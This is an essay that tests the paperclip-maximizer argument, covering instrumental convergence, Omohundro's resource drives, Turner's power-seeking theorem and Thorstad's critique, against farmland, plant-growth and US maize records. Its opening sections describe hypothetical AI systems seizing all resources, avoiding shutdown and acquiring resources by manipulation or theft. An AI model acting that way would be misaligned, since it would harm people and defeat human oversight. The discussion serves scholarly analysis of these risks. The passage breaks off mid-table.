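# Do production systems with a single target expand without limit? The record of farming and other industries, and what it implies for AI

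## The argument that a single goal takes everything, and how records could test it

A production system with a single target is an organised effort to increase one measured quantity that its owners, paymasters or planners want more of, such as grain per hectare or tonnes of fish landed. Every such system uses land, water, energy or living things that could have served other purposes, and its resource capture is the share it takes from those other uses. How far capture goes before something stops it is a question for economics and ecology. Because of a thought experiment about paperclips, it also matters in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

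In the thought experiment, a very capable machine has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the whole planet into paperclip factories. That outcome is unbounded capture, meaning capture that continues until the physical supply is gone. Nobody has built such a machine, but people have pushed farms, fisheries and mines hard to improve a single measure for decades, and there are records of how much those systems took and where they stopped. These records can test part of the intuition behind the thought experiment, though which part depends on what the argument assumes.

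### The paperclip argument, premise by premise

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the paperclip example on a mailing list, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team making a mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine ends up with making paperclips as its top goal, and it turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

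The argument depends on four assumptions: the goal has no end point, resources help achieve it, the agent values nothing else, and the agent is able to take the resources it can use.

A goal is open-ended if no finite quantity completes it. "As many paperclips as possible" is open-ended, while an order for a thousand boxes does not seem to be. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with open-ended goals are possible. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that giving a machine an arbitrary goal may be hard in practice, though he thinks a simple goal would be easier to build in than human-like values.

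The assumption about resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a talk on the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, among them resources and self-preservation.

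*Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an exact condition for when a goal implies using all available energy. A goal does so if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making as many paperclips as possible meets the condition, since more energy always allows a few more clips. So does keeping one button pressed for as long as possible, because the mass and energy of another star could always slightly improve the button's defences. An agent with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for its impact on the world would not meet it. Arbital's claim that most goals do is a judgement about the space of possible goals, not a theorem, and the article only partly formalises it, using an arbitrary threshold of 90 percent.

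Arbital also warns that showing a strategy beats doing nothing does not show that an agent would choose it. A $20,000 flight would get you to San Francisco, but you would not buy it if a $400 ticket were also on sale. For convergence to hold, acquiring resources has to beat every available alternative.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the agent values nothing else, as Omohundro's example of a chess robot shows. The robot's utility function, the numerical score it assigns to outcomes, rewards only winning games against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that such a function gives no negative weight to murder. If other people hold resources that would help, the robot has reason to get them by trade, manipulation, theft or worse, whichever works best. The argument therefore implies that the robot would choose between buying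 and stealing purely by their effect on its chess, not that it would steal in every case.

The argument also depends on how much power the agent has. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls this position a "decisive strategic advantage". Without it, the agent has to deal with others who also want the land and the iron. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that an agent competing with others of similar powers may not benefit from expanding, or may find that rivals have already secured everything within reach. He made the same concession for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily.

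Some objections don't address these premises. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of domineering machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. He may well be right about the urge, but the paperclip machine takes the iron to make paperclips, not to dominate anyone. An effective objection has to refute one of the four assumptions or show that together they prove less than they seem to.

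### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the assumptions prove less than the argument for catastrophe needs. He notes that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence infers a claim about agents from a claim about goals. The claim about goals, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The claim about agents, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of agents would likely pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

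He uses money as an example. It would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive a salary every month. That does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks control of the world, partly because the prospect does not appeal to most people. So an agent can pursue something that would help with all its goals, yet pursue it only to a modest degree.

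The paperclip machine escapes this objection by stipulation, since its designers left out everything that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. The dispute is then over whether real AI systems would resemble it. The usual argument is that they might because they could be misaligned, meaning that their goals could be undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, he argues, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss. He grants that training goes wrong in small ways, as when an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. But these cases often involve very simple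 systems, and he thinks that systems trained on nearly all of human writing are much less likely to err so crudely. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds. However, a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it had a task and the means to complete it.

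In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical argument that agents tend to seek power. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose one move leads to a region with more options than another. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, the larger region is the better choice in at least as many shufflings as the smaller one. Being switched off is a state that leads only to itself, the smallest possible region, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

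Thorstad raises three difficulties. First, the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this leads to taking resources from everyone else. Second, the result depends on how one maps the agent's possible states. If the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go in and stay there. Third, counting shufflings is little evidence about the values that training would produce. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not close to having the opposite preference, however many ways of harming her one can list. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also uses decision theory to test the thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?*, and Thorstad draws on his work to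 argue that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about what the agent wants.

Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic pursuit, which leaves open whether some agent would engage in it. His distinction helps the study of farms and fisheries by separating facts that are easy to confuse. Land is obviously useful for growing grain, and grain growers obviously acquire it. How much land they go on to take is a separate matter of degree, which production records measure.

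### Total, profit and ratio targets

How many resources a system captures depends heavily on the form of its target. A total target, such as "as many paperclips as possible", counts output without subtracting anything for the resources used. A profit target counts the value of output minus the cost of inputs. A ratio target counts output per unit of some resource, such as tonnes per hectare. In ordinary speech, people call all three "maximizing production".

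Suppose that there are 10,000 hectares of land in total, that x hectares yield 100√x units of output, and that each unit sells for 1. Four hundred hectares then yield only twice as much as one hundred. Each further hectare adds less output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. One more hectare adds about 50/√x units, which is 5 when the producer already has 100 hectares, 2.5 at 400 hectares and 0.5 at 10,000.

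A producer with a profit target who pays w for each hectare expands as long as the next hectare brings in more than w. Expansion stops where 50/√x = w, or x = (50/w)². A producer with a total target ignores w and expands as long as the next hectare adds anything, which in this example it always does.

| Target | Cost per hectare (w) | Land taken | Share of supply | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 5 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 |
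| Profit | 2.5 | 400 | 4% | 2,000 |
| Profit | 1 | 2,500 | 25% | 5,000 |
| Profit | 0.5 or less | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Total | no effect | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Ratio (output per hectare) | no effect | as little as possible | near 0% | near 0 |

Every row assumes the same technology and the same diminishing returns. At a cost of 5, the producer with a profit target takes 1 percent of the land. Halving the cost quadruples the land taken, and once the cost falls to 0.5, this producer takes everything, as the producer with a total target does. Diminishing returns lower the value of each additional hectare, but they stop an optimizer only when inputs cost it something. If the next hectare is free, even a tiny value is reason enough to take it.

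Bostrom made this point about machines in 2012. He expected that as technology matured, acquiring resources in space would take far less effort, so expansion could continue indefinitely even if returns declined steeply. Impatience would not stop it either. An agent that discounts the future puts almost no present value on resources it will gain in a hundred million years, but it discounts the effort of fetching them by the same factor, so the comparison between the two doesn't change. His argument depends on acquisition being easy, and he acknowledged that an agent without easy means of acquisition might not bother.

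The cost of land on a market is largely opportunity cost, which is what the land would have been worth in its best other use. If a dairy farmer would pay 5 for a hectare, the grain grower has to pay at least 5 to get it, so the dairy farmer's loss enters the grain grower's accounts. This works only for uses that someone can charge for. If the hectare is forest, and the people who value it as forest neither own it nor bid for it, their loss does not enter the grower's accounts. In the extreme case of open access, where no one owns or rations a resource and anyone may take it, w falls to the expense of taking it, and a profit target starts to produce the same behaviour as a total target.

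A paperclip machine would face opportunity costs too, but only between its own uses of resources. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system divides resources among its parts until an extra unit would contribute equally everywhere. Suppose the producer with the total target runs two separate processes, each yielding 100 times the square root of its land in hectares. It does best by giving each 5,000 hectares, for a combined output of about 14,100. The producer economises by dividing its land this way, but it leaves none for anyone else because it considers only its own uses.

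The ratio target has the opposite effect. Output per hectare in the example is 100/√x, which is 100 for a single hectare, 10 at 100 hectares and 1 at 10,000, so the best score comes from farming as little as possible. Real production usually needs some minimum scale, which makes the best size larger. If the first 100 hectares go to roads and buildings and yield nothing, so that output is 100√(x − 100), the ratio is highest at 200 hectares, and a producer paid on the ratio alone would stop there, with 98 percent of the land untouched. But a ratio target discourages use only of the resource it divides by. A grower paid for tonnes per hectare has no reason to save water or fertiliser, and if those are free, has the same incentive to use more of them as a grower paid for total tonnes.

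### What would count as evidence

A record bears on the paperclip intuition if it shows what share of the whole physical supply of a resource within reach the system took. Output figures don't show this. In the example, a fall in the cost of land from 5 to 2.5 doubles output, which would look like runaway growth on a chart, but 96 percent of the land remains free.

The share of that supply in use when growth stopped also matters. A system that levels off at 95 percent has probably run short of supply, but at 4 percent some other obstacle has stopped it. Living resources need more care, because harvesting can shrink the supply. A catch might fall because the fleet held back or because few fish remain, and finding out which requires an estimate of the stock.

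The most telling evidence is what happened after a check was loosened. A check is binding if loosening it would let the system grow. Suppose land costs 2.5 and the law also caps the producer at 100 hectares. An observer who sees 100 hectares in use might think the price is the limit. If the price halves and land use stays at 100, the price was not binding. If land use rises to 400 when the cap is removed, the cap was binding. Even then, the producer has not expanded without limit, because the price now holds it at 400. A system that expands each time a check is loosened, until it reaches the physical supply, supports the paperclip intuition. If a system doesn't expand after its checks are loosened, even with plenty of the resource left, that is evidence against the intuition, at least for targets of that kind.

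Several things usually change at once in the historical record, so most such readings will be uncertain. The choice of cases can also bias the answer. Choosing industries notorious for excess will make capture look normal, while choosing industries that still thrive leaves out any that used up the resources they depended on.

The largest limitation of this evidence is that most real firms have profit targets and pay for most of what they use. When such a firm stops at 1 percent of the land, its behavior is consistent with the arithmetic for an optimizer facing a price. It doesn't refute the paperclip argument, which concerns an agent that need not pay. Firms also lack the power that the argument assumes, since they have rivals and live under laws. Their records can partly test the intuition by showing how strong the pressure to expand is, and how much of the restraint comes from prices and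 rules that the firm did not choose. Closer approximations to a total target exist where a government orders output almost regardless of cost, or where producers draw on an open-access resource. Even there, the people doing the work also want wages, safety and time at home, so no human record contains an agent that values only its target.

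## World farmland since 1960

Farming occupies more than a third of the world's land. If pressure to raise output leads to ever-growing resource capture, farming records ought to show it. Many millions of separate producers do the farming. Most of them sell what they grow and pay for at least some of what they use, so farming as a whole is closer to having a profit target than a total target. Crop researchers have spent six decades raising yield (output per hectare), which is a ratio target.

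The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) compiles the basic figures from censuses, government reports and expert estimates. According to its *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), farmland covered 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, with 1.6 billion in cropland and 3.2 billion in permanent meadow and pasture. Forest covered another 4.05 billion hectares, and desert, ice, barren ground and built-up land covered the remaining 4.15 billion. Between 2001 and 2023, cropland grew by 78 million hectares while pasture shrank by about 150 million, so total farmland fell by about 2 percent.

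Over a longer period, farmland grew slowly. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) finds 8 percent more farmland in 2023 than in 1964, with cropland up 16 percent and pasture up 4 percent. Total farm output tripled over the same years, according to *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*, an article about the study in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. So most of the extra output came from land that people already farmed.

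Cereals show most clearly that output grew mainly through higher yields. World cereal output rose by 213 percent, yields by 184 percent and the harvested area by only 10 percent. FAO attributes 95 percent of the increase in output to yields, but the share depends on how one treats the higher yields on the added land. A logarithmic split gives yields about 92 percent. Farmers also harvest their fields more often. The area harvested in a year rose from 75 percent of cropland in 1964 to 95 percent in 2023. FAO lacks figures for single crops, so it assumes that cereals followed this average. If they did, the land growing cereals fell from 890 to 780 million hectares.

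The global average combines very different regional trends. In Europe, cereal yields more than tripled and the harvested area fell by over 40 percent. In Africa, yields nearly doubled, but the harvested area more than doubled.

The global trend has continued. FAO's latest update, *More food, longer supply chains and new vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that world farm output was 62 percent higher in 2024 than in 2000, on 2 percent less land.

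### Has farmland peaked?

Some researchers conclude that the millennia-long expansion of farmland is over. Our World in Data's *After millennia of agricultural expansion, the world has passed 'peak agricultural land'* (2022) compares three reconstructions of global land use. They differ on how much land is farmed and when it peaked, but all three show that the peak has passed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on FAO data from 1961 onwards and would share any error in it. One of them also shows a small recent rebound.

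The net decline in farmland since 2001 is entirely in pasture, which is the hardest part to measure. Grazing land often has no clear edge, and countries differ in what they count. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) puts total farmland at 5 to 6 billion hectares, depending on the definition of pasture. That range is about 13 times as wide as the net decline. Estimates of the decline also differ between FAO releases. *Land statistics and indicators*, an earlier release, had pasture falling by 6 percent between 2000 and 2020, whereas the 2025 release has it falling by 4 percent between 2001 and 2023. Either pasture recovered quickly after 2020 or the estimates changed.

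Much of the growth in meat consumption has been in pork and chicken, which don't need grazing land, and some beef production has moved from open range to grain feeding. These changes plausibly explain why pasture has shrunk even as people eat more meat, but they also shift part of the demand for land onto cropland. Our World in Data reports that almost half of the world's cropland grows animal feed.

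Nobody in this dispute thinks that cropland has peaked, and satellite images show it growing faster than FAO's totals do. *Global maps of cropland extent and change show accelerated cropland expansion* (Potapov, Turubanova and colleagues, 2022) estimates that cropland grew by 9 percent between 2003 and 2019, to 1,244 million hectares, and that the annual rate of expansion nearly doubled over that period. About half of the new cropland replaced natural vegetation.

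Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, notes that the maps leave out shifting cultivation and tree crops such as oil palm. This helps explain why their total is more than 300 million hectares below FAO's. FAO's cropland also includes fallow fields, which have become scarcer as farmers plant more often. FAO's count of land under temporary crops such as wheat and maize grew by 11 percent between 2001 and 2023, or about 0.5 percent a year. That is close to the satellite rate and more than double the growth rate of FAO's total cropland. The acceleration is less certain because the margins of error are wide. For Africa, where the maps show the most expansion, Potapov and colleagues estimate an increase of 53.2 million hectares, plus or minus 39.4 million.

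Even if total farmland is falling, farmers are mostly clearing land in different places from those they leave. Pasture has contracted most in arid regions and has kept expanding in many tropical countries. FAO's *Land at the crossroads of global challenges* records a loss of 109 million hectares of forest between 2001 and 2023, a period in which farmland shrank by 75 million. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland grew by 69 million hectares while forest shrank by 72 million. Farming can therefore take over large areas in particular places, above all at the edge of tropical forests, while the world total is flat or falling.

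### The share of plant growth that people take

Land area is a crude measure of farming because a hectare of thinly grazed range counts the same as a hectare of wheat. Ecologists therefore also estimate the human appropriation of net primary production, which is the carbon that plants turn into new growth each year. The estimate includes both the growth that people harvest, graze or burn and the growth they prevent by replacing natural vegetation with something less productive.

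Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 10 tonnes of carbon a year. Farmers clear it and plant a crop that grows 7 tonnes, of which they harvest 5. Replacing the forest also prevented 3 tonnes of growth, so they have appropriated 8 tonnes, or 80 percent of the potential. The other 2 tonnes remain for everything else that lives there.

Krausmann and colleagues made this calculation for nine years between 1910 and 2005. They used a vegetation model to estimate growth without human land use, and took most of the other data from statistics on crops, timber and livestock. They found that appropriation rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or from 13 to 25 percent of potential growth, while population grew almost fourfold and economic output 17-fold. Under other assumptions the increase in tonnes ranged from 99 to 129 percent, so the doubling looks fairly secure. The estimates are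 weaker for grazing and forestry, because the evidence on how they affect plant growth conflicts and the researchers assumed no loss of growth on forest or on natural grassland in good condition.

Early in the period, harvests took 41 percent of the potential plant growth on cropland, and lower productivity prevented another 49 percent. By 2005, harvests took 69 percent and lower productivity prevented 21 percent. The total was 90 percent in both cases, so farming already left little of cropland's potential growth a century ago. Higher yields mainly turned growth that would have been lost into growth that people could use. Total appropriation rose largely because the area of cropland almost doubled, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, and because people took more from pasture and forest.

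Fossil fuels also slowed the growth of farmland. They replaced firewood and powered the tractors that replaced draft animals, which had needed 15 to 20 percent of all farmland in Austria before 1950. Some of the slowdown therefore came from using fossil fuels in place of land.

In the Western industrial countries, appropriation reached 23 percent in the 1980s and then levelled off. In the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, it fell from 22 to 16 percent after communism and its farming system collapsed. Those economies shrank in many ways at once, so the effect of ending state production targets can't be isolated.

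Krausmann and colleagues projected that appropriation would be 27 to 29 percent in 2050 if past gains in efficiency continued. Even with those gains, it would reach 44 percent if a large expansion of bioenergy added 250 exajoules a year to the roughly 50 that people already got from biomass. The contrast suggests that limited demand has done much to hold appropriation down. People can eat only so much, but they could burn far more plant matter than they do if energy policy or prices favoured it.

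A later paper, *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary productivity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), finds that the rise continued. It compares appropriation with a proposed ceiling of 47 percent of potential plant growth. The ceiling rests on an earlier estimate that people cannot or should not harvest the other 53 percent, which grows in roots, in protected areas or in wilderness without roads. The gap between appropriation and this ceiling shrank from 18.0 percent of potential growth in 2004 to 17.0 percent in 2017. The trend is more useful here than the level, because the published figures imply that people took either about 23 or about 30 percent in 2017, depending on which figure one starts from.

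Wang and colleagues' projections are much more worrying than those from 2013. In two of their five scenarios for population and income, appropriation passes the ceiling by 2040. They assume that the plant growth needed per dollar of goods keeps falling at its recent pace, which they find is too slow to offset fast economic growth. The 2013 projections extended a much longer record, in which appropriation per dollar fell by almost 90%. Much depends on whether people keep spending most of their extra income on things other than food and timber as they get richer.

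### When higher yields spare land

Higher yields reduce the land needed for a given harvest, but they also make crops cheaper to produce, so people buy more of them. This is a rebound effect, in which a gain in efficiency lowers a product's price and the resulting increase in demand uses up some or all of the resource saved.

A short derivation shows which effect wins. Let yields rise by a factor *a*, and suppose that the price falls in step, to 1/*a* of its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If it is constant, dividing the price by *a* multiplies the quantity sold by *a*^*e*. The land needed is the quantity divided by the yield, so land use changes by a factor of

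*a*^*e* / *a* = *a*^(*e* − 1).

If *e* is below 1, higher yields reduce the land in use. If *e* is above 1, they increase it. For a doubling of yields (*a* = 2) the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Price | Quantity sold | Land used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −50% | +23% | −38% |
| 1 | −50% | +100% | no change |
| 1.5 | −50% | +183% | +41% |

Staple foods should have a low elasticity because of satiation, the point at which having more of something is of no further value to a person. A family with enough bread buys little more when bread gets cheaper. Elasticity should be higher for products that have many uses or that people buy more of when they can afford to.

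The elasticity of demand is also higher for one region's crop than for the market as a whole. A region that supplies a tenth of a market where demand has an elasticity of 0.3 faces an elasticity of at least 3 for its own crop, because a 1% increase in total sales would be a 10% increase in its own if it supplied all of the extra crop. It can also win customers from competitors. A gain in yields confined to one exporting region can therefore expand farming there even while it saves land worldwide.

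The formula holds everything else constant, but other influences on demand also changed. Cereal yields in 2023 were 2.84 times those of 1964. At an elasticity of 0.3, the harvested area should have fallen by about 52 percent, but it rose by 10 percent. To account for the difference, other causes must have multiplied demand by about 2.3. World population alone grew roughly two and a half times, which is enough to explain it. Higher yields can therefore spare a great deal of land that would otherwise have been farmed, even if the total area never falls.

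How much land the yield gains spared depends on the rebound in demand. At 1964 yields, the 2023 cereal harvest would have required about 2.1 billion hectares instead of 741 million, an apparent saving of nearly 1.4 billion. But at those yields grain would have cost more, and people would have bought less of it. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a harvested area of about 1.5 billion hectares without the gains, which reduces the saving to 0.8 billion, still equal to half the world's cropland. The calculation assumes that prices fell in proportion to the rise in yields, which is doubtful for recent decades, since FAO finds that real food prices have risen over the past 25 years.

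### Staple foods against export crops

Staples and export crops have used land differently, as expected if elasticity matters in the way the derivation implies. World cereal output rose by 27 percent between 2010 and 2024, mainly through higher yields, according to FAO. Over the same years, output of oil palm fruit rose by 77 percent and of soya beans by 50 percent, mainly through an increase in area. Permanent crops, which include oil palm, coffee and cocoa and mostly serve world markets, took up 42 percent more land in 2023 than in 2001.

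This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. A rebound starts with a rise in yields, and most of the growth in oil palm and soya came from something other than higher yields. If area accounted for just half of the growth in palm output, in proportional terms, yields and area would each have risen by about 33 percent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, that rise in yields would have expanded the area by only about 15 percent. Most of the new plantations must reflect growing demand for vegetable oil, together with land cheap enough to meet it. Testing for a rebound would require separating price falls caused by better yields from everything else that moved demand, which isn't possible with these production figures.

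Demand for crops can also grow for reasons other than food. Biofuel rules have made maize, a staple food, a source of ethanol for cars, and people can use more maize as fuel than they can eat.

The OECD (2026) expects cereal yields to grow by 0.9 percent a year to 2035, slightly slower than demand, with the area under cereals growing by 0.1 percent a year. If demand rises by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in yields, these forecasts imply that other causes raise demand by about 0.73 percent a year. If yields grew only half as fast as expected, the area would grow by about 0.4 percent a year, four times the forecast.

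Growth in farm productivity is already slowing. Total factor productivity compares farm output with all the land, labour, capital and materials used to produce it. AgriNews (2024) reports that its growth rose from under 0.1 percent a year in the 1960s to nearly 2 percent in 2001–2010, then slowed to 1.1 percent in the following decade. FAO now puts productivity growth below 0.5 percent a year, the weakest pace in six decades, and cites climate change, new pests and declining public money for research.

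FAO rates about 4 billion hectares of land as prime or good for crops, two and a half times the present cropland of 1.6 billion hectares. It estimates that feeding the world will take 1.9 billion hectares of cropland in 2050 and 2.1 billion in the mid-2080s, when population should peak at about 10.3 billion. Asia has broadly reached its limit, but worldwide, a shortage of suitable land does not explain why cropland has not expanded further. FAO still considers the scope for expansion very limited, because much of the remaining land is forest, grassland or wetland that it thinks should stay that way. FAO's view limits what farmers do only where an owner, a price or a law enforces it.

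### From land to nitrogen and water

Yield is output per hectare, and farmers have raised it partly by using more of other inputs, including fertiliser. The average hectare of cropland received 116 kilograms of fertiliser in 2023, more than four times as much as in 1964. Because cropland also expanded, total fertiliser use rose more than four and a half times, while farmland area rose by 8 percent.

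Fertiliser made the largest difference to the nitrogen cycle. Krausmann and colleagues note that people have doubled the environment's reactive nitrogen (nitrogen in forms that readily take part in chemical and biological processes). Energy use in farming also grew, but crops contained far more energy than farming used. Farming and fertiliser production used 13 exajoules in 2005, while the energy in crops and their residues had risen from 41 exajoules a year in 1910 to 155.

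Farmers buy fertiliser and fuel, so a profit target gives them some reason to economise. They rarely pay for the damage done by greenhouse gases or by nitrogen that washes into rivers. Some of the harm from the intensive farming that spared land has therefore fallen on people and ecosystems outside the farm. Such farming has also damaged farmland itself. FAO estimates that unsustainable practices have degraded 996 million hectares of farmland, about a fifth of the total, which lowers what that land can produce.

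Water use has risen, as fertiliser use has. The irrigated area more than doubled between 1964 and 2023, and agriculture now accounts for 72 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. Its withdrawals are still rising, although the area of farmland has levelled off. More than 60 percent of irrigated cropland is in places with high or very high water stress, meaning that people already take a large share of the renewable fresh water there.

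## American maize

A single crop shows what slows expansion more clearly than world totals, which mix many crops and countries. Maize, which Americans call corn, covers more land in the United States than any other crop. *Crop Production Historical Track Records* (2026), from the statistics service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA NASS), gives its area, yield and price back to 1866. American figures are in acres (0.4 hectares each) and bushels (about 25 kilograms of maize each).

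### Eight times the maize from 11 percent more land

In an average year of the 1930s, farmers harvested 2.0 billion bushels from 82 million acres. In 2025 they harvested 17.02 billion bushels from 91.3 million acres, which is 8.5 times the output from 11 percent more land. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 lowered the 1930s average, but even compared with 1932, a good year, the 2025 crop was 6.6 times as large and came from 6 percent less land.

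| Year | Harvested area (million acres) | Yield (bushels per acre) | Output (billion bushels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| 1899 | 94.6 | 28.0 | 2.6 |
| 1930s average | 82.0 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| 1969 | 54.6 | 85.9 | 4.7 |
| 2006 | 70.6 | 149.1 | 10.5 |
| 2025 | 91.3 | 186.5 | 17.0 |

The area under maize fell by a third from the 1930s to 1969 and has since risen by two-thirds. On a logarithmic split between land and yield, extra land accounts for only 5 percent of the growth in output since the 1930s, but 40 percent of the growth since 1969. Acreage was low in the 1960s partly because federal programmes paid farmers to leave maize land idle. Another such programme helped to cut planting by 26 percent in 1983. Some of the later expansion was therefore a return to land that the government had paid farmers not to use.

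Maize also replaced other crops. Farmers planted 47 million acres of oats in 1955 and 2.2 million in 2024. The total area planted with the main crops fell from 375 million acres in 1932 to 312 million in 2025, though the list of crops changed slightly. Maize covered 30 percent of that area in 1932 and 32 percent in 2025. Some of the abandoned cropland now lies under houses or trees, but the 63-million-acre decline suggests that a physical shortage of land does not limit maize.

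### How a large harvest lowers the price

Price is the more likely check on expansion. If the elasticity of demand for maize is 0.5, buyers take about half a percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. Growers could then sell all of a 10 percent larger harvest only if the price fell by 17 percent (1.1 to the power of −2 is 0.83). They would sell 1.1 times as much at 0.83 times the price, so their total revenue would be 9 percent lower than from the smaller crop. A larger harvest lowers total revenue whenever the elasticity is below 1.

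The fall in price makes poor land unprofitable first. If two fields each cost $800 an acre to farm, and one yields 200 bushels an acre and the other 160, they break even at $4 and $5 a bushel. At $5.50 both are profitable. If the price falls by 17 percent, to about $4.55, the better field still earns $109 an acre, but the poorer one loses $73. A farmer who expects low prices to last will stop growing maize on the poorer field.

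Some recent harvests were larger than the previous year's but worth less. In 2013 output rose by 29 percent after a drought year, the price fell by 35 percent, and the crop was worth 16 percent less. The 2023 crop was 12 percent larger than the one before and worth 22 percent less. In 2025, however, output rose by 14 percent and the price fell by only 3 percent, to $4.10 a bushel, so the record crop was worth more. Demand had also grown. Bond, Ramsey and Huang (2026), in *Feed Outlook*, reported that buyers used more maize that autumn than in any earlier quarter. They still expected stocks to exceed 2.2 billion bushels at the end of the season, up from about 1.6 billion.

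The price was still too low for many growers. Hoosier Ag Today's *Bumper Crop, Lean Times* puts it at $4.15 a bushel, against a five-year average of $5.10. Paulson, Schnitkey and colleagues (2026) report in *Spring Revision to 2026 Illinois Crop Budgets* that Illinois growers lost between $30 and $83 an acre on maize in 2025, depending on the region. They estimated that breaking even in 2026 would take about $4.80 a bushel in the north and centre of the state, and more than $5 in the south.

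Those break-even prices include average rent, and rent depends on what tenants expect to earn. If losses continue, rents should fall, which would lower the break-even prices. A field that loses money at today's rent may therefore stay in maize for years.

Low prices also do little to limit expansion where land is cheap. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, a research group at the University of Tennessee, notes that yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre from 1866 to 1940. Output grew in the late nineteenth century because the area in maize more than tripled, even as the price fell from $0.65 to $0.29. Much of that fall was general deflation, so farmers were hurt less than it suggests. Settlers could also get frontier land for very little, so it was worth planting at prices that would not have covered a modern rent.

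### What farmers did in 2026

Farmers planted 96.7 million acres of maize in 2026, only 2 percent less than the year before, despite a glut and several years of losses. If low prices strongly limited planting, the drop should have been larger. Land moved between crops, and farmers planted more soya. Farm Policy News' *USDA Reports Largest-Ever Combined Corn & Soy Planted Acreage* puts the combined area of the two crops, the country's largest, at a record 183.5 million acres.

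The price recovered somewhat. AgriNews' *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks* (2026) reports the department's November forecast of a 15.9-billion-bushel harvest, 7 percent below the record, and an average price of $4.60 a bushel. Lower yields contributed more to the smaller crop than lower acreage did. Even $4.60 is below the Illinois break-even price.

Farmers can have good reasons to plant at a loss. Much of the cost of a crop, such as rent and machinery payments, is due whether or not they plant, so they lose less by planting as long as the harvest covers seed, fertiliser and fuel. The alternatives to maize also looked poor. In Reuters' *As U.S. agriculture flails, farmers see big corn acres as best bet* (2026), a Nebraska farmer expected to lose money on soya and perhaps to break even on maize if the yield was extraordinary or the price improved. A farmer in North Dakota planned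 to grow 15 percent more maize, his most profitable crop of 2025. Thousands of farmers making the same decision would lower the national price, though his extra acres alone would not noticeably affect it.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In the 1950s the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described what happens when farmers adopt a new technology. A farmer who adopts a better seed early gets a larger harvest and sells it at the old price. As other farmers adopt the seed, total output rises and the price falls. The remaining farmers then have to adopt it to limit their losses, and those who can't keep up sell or rent out their land. Cochrane called this a treadmill, because farmers keep adopting better technology without becoming better off.

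Suppose many identical farms each sell 100 tonnes at $100 a tonne, with costs of $9,000. A new seed costs $300 more per farm and raises the harvest by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price stays at $100 if only one farm adopts the seed, and falls to about $83 if nearly all do. The profit of a single farm is then:

| | Other farms keep the old seed | Other farms adopt the new seed |
|---|---|---|
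| This farm keeps the old seed | $1,000 | −$736 |
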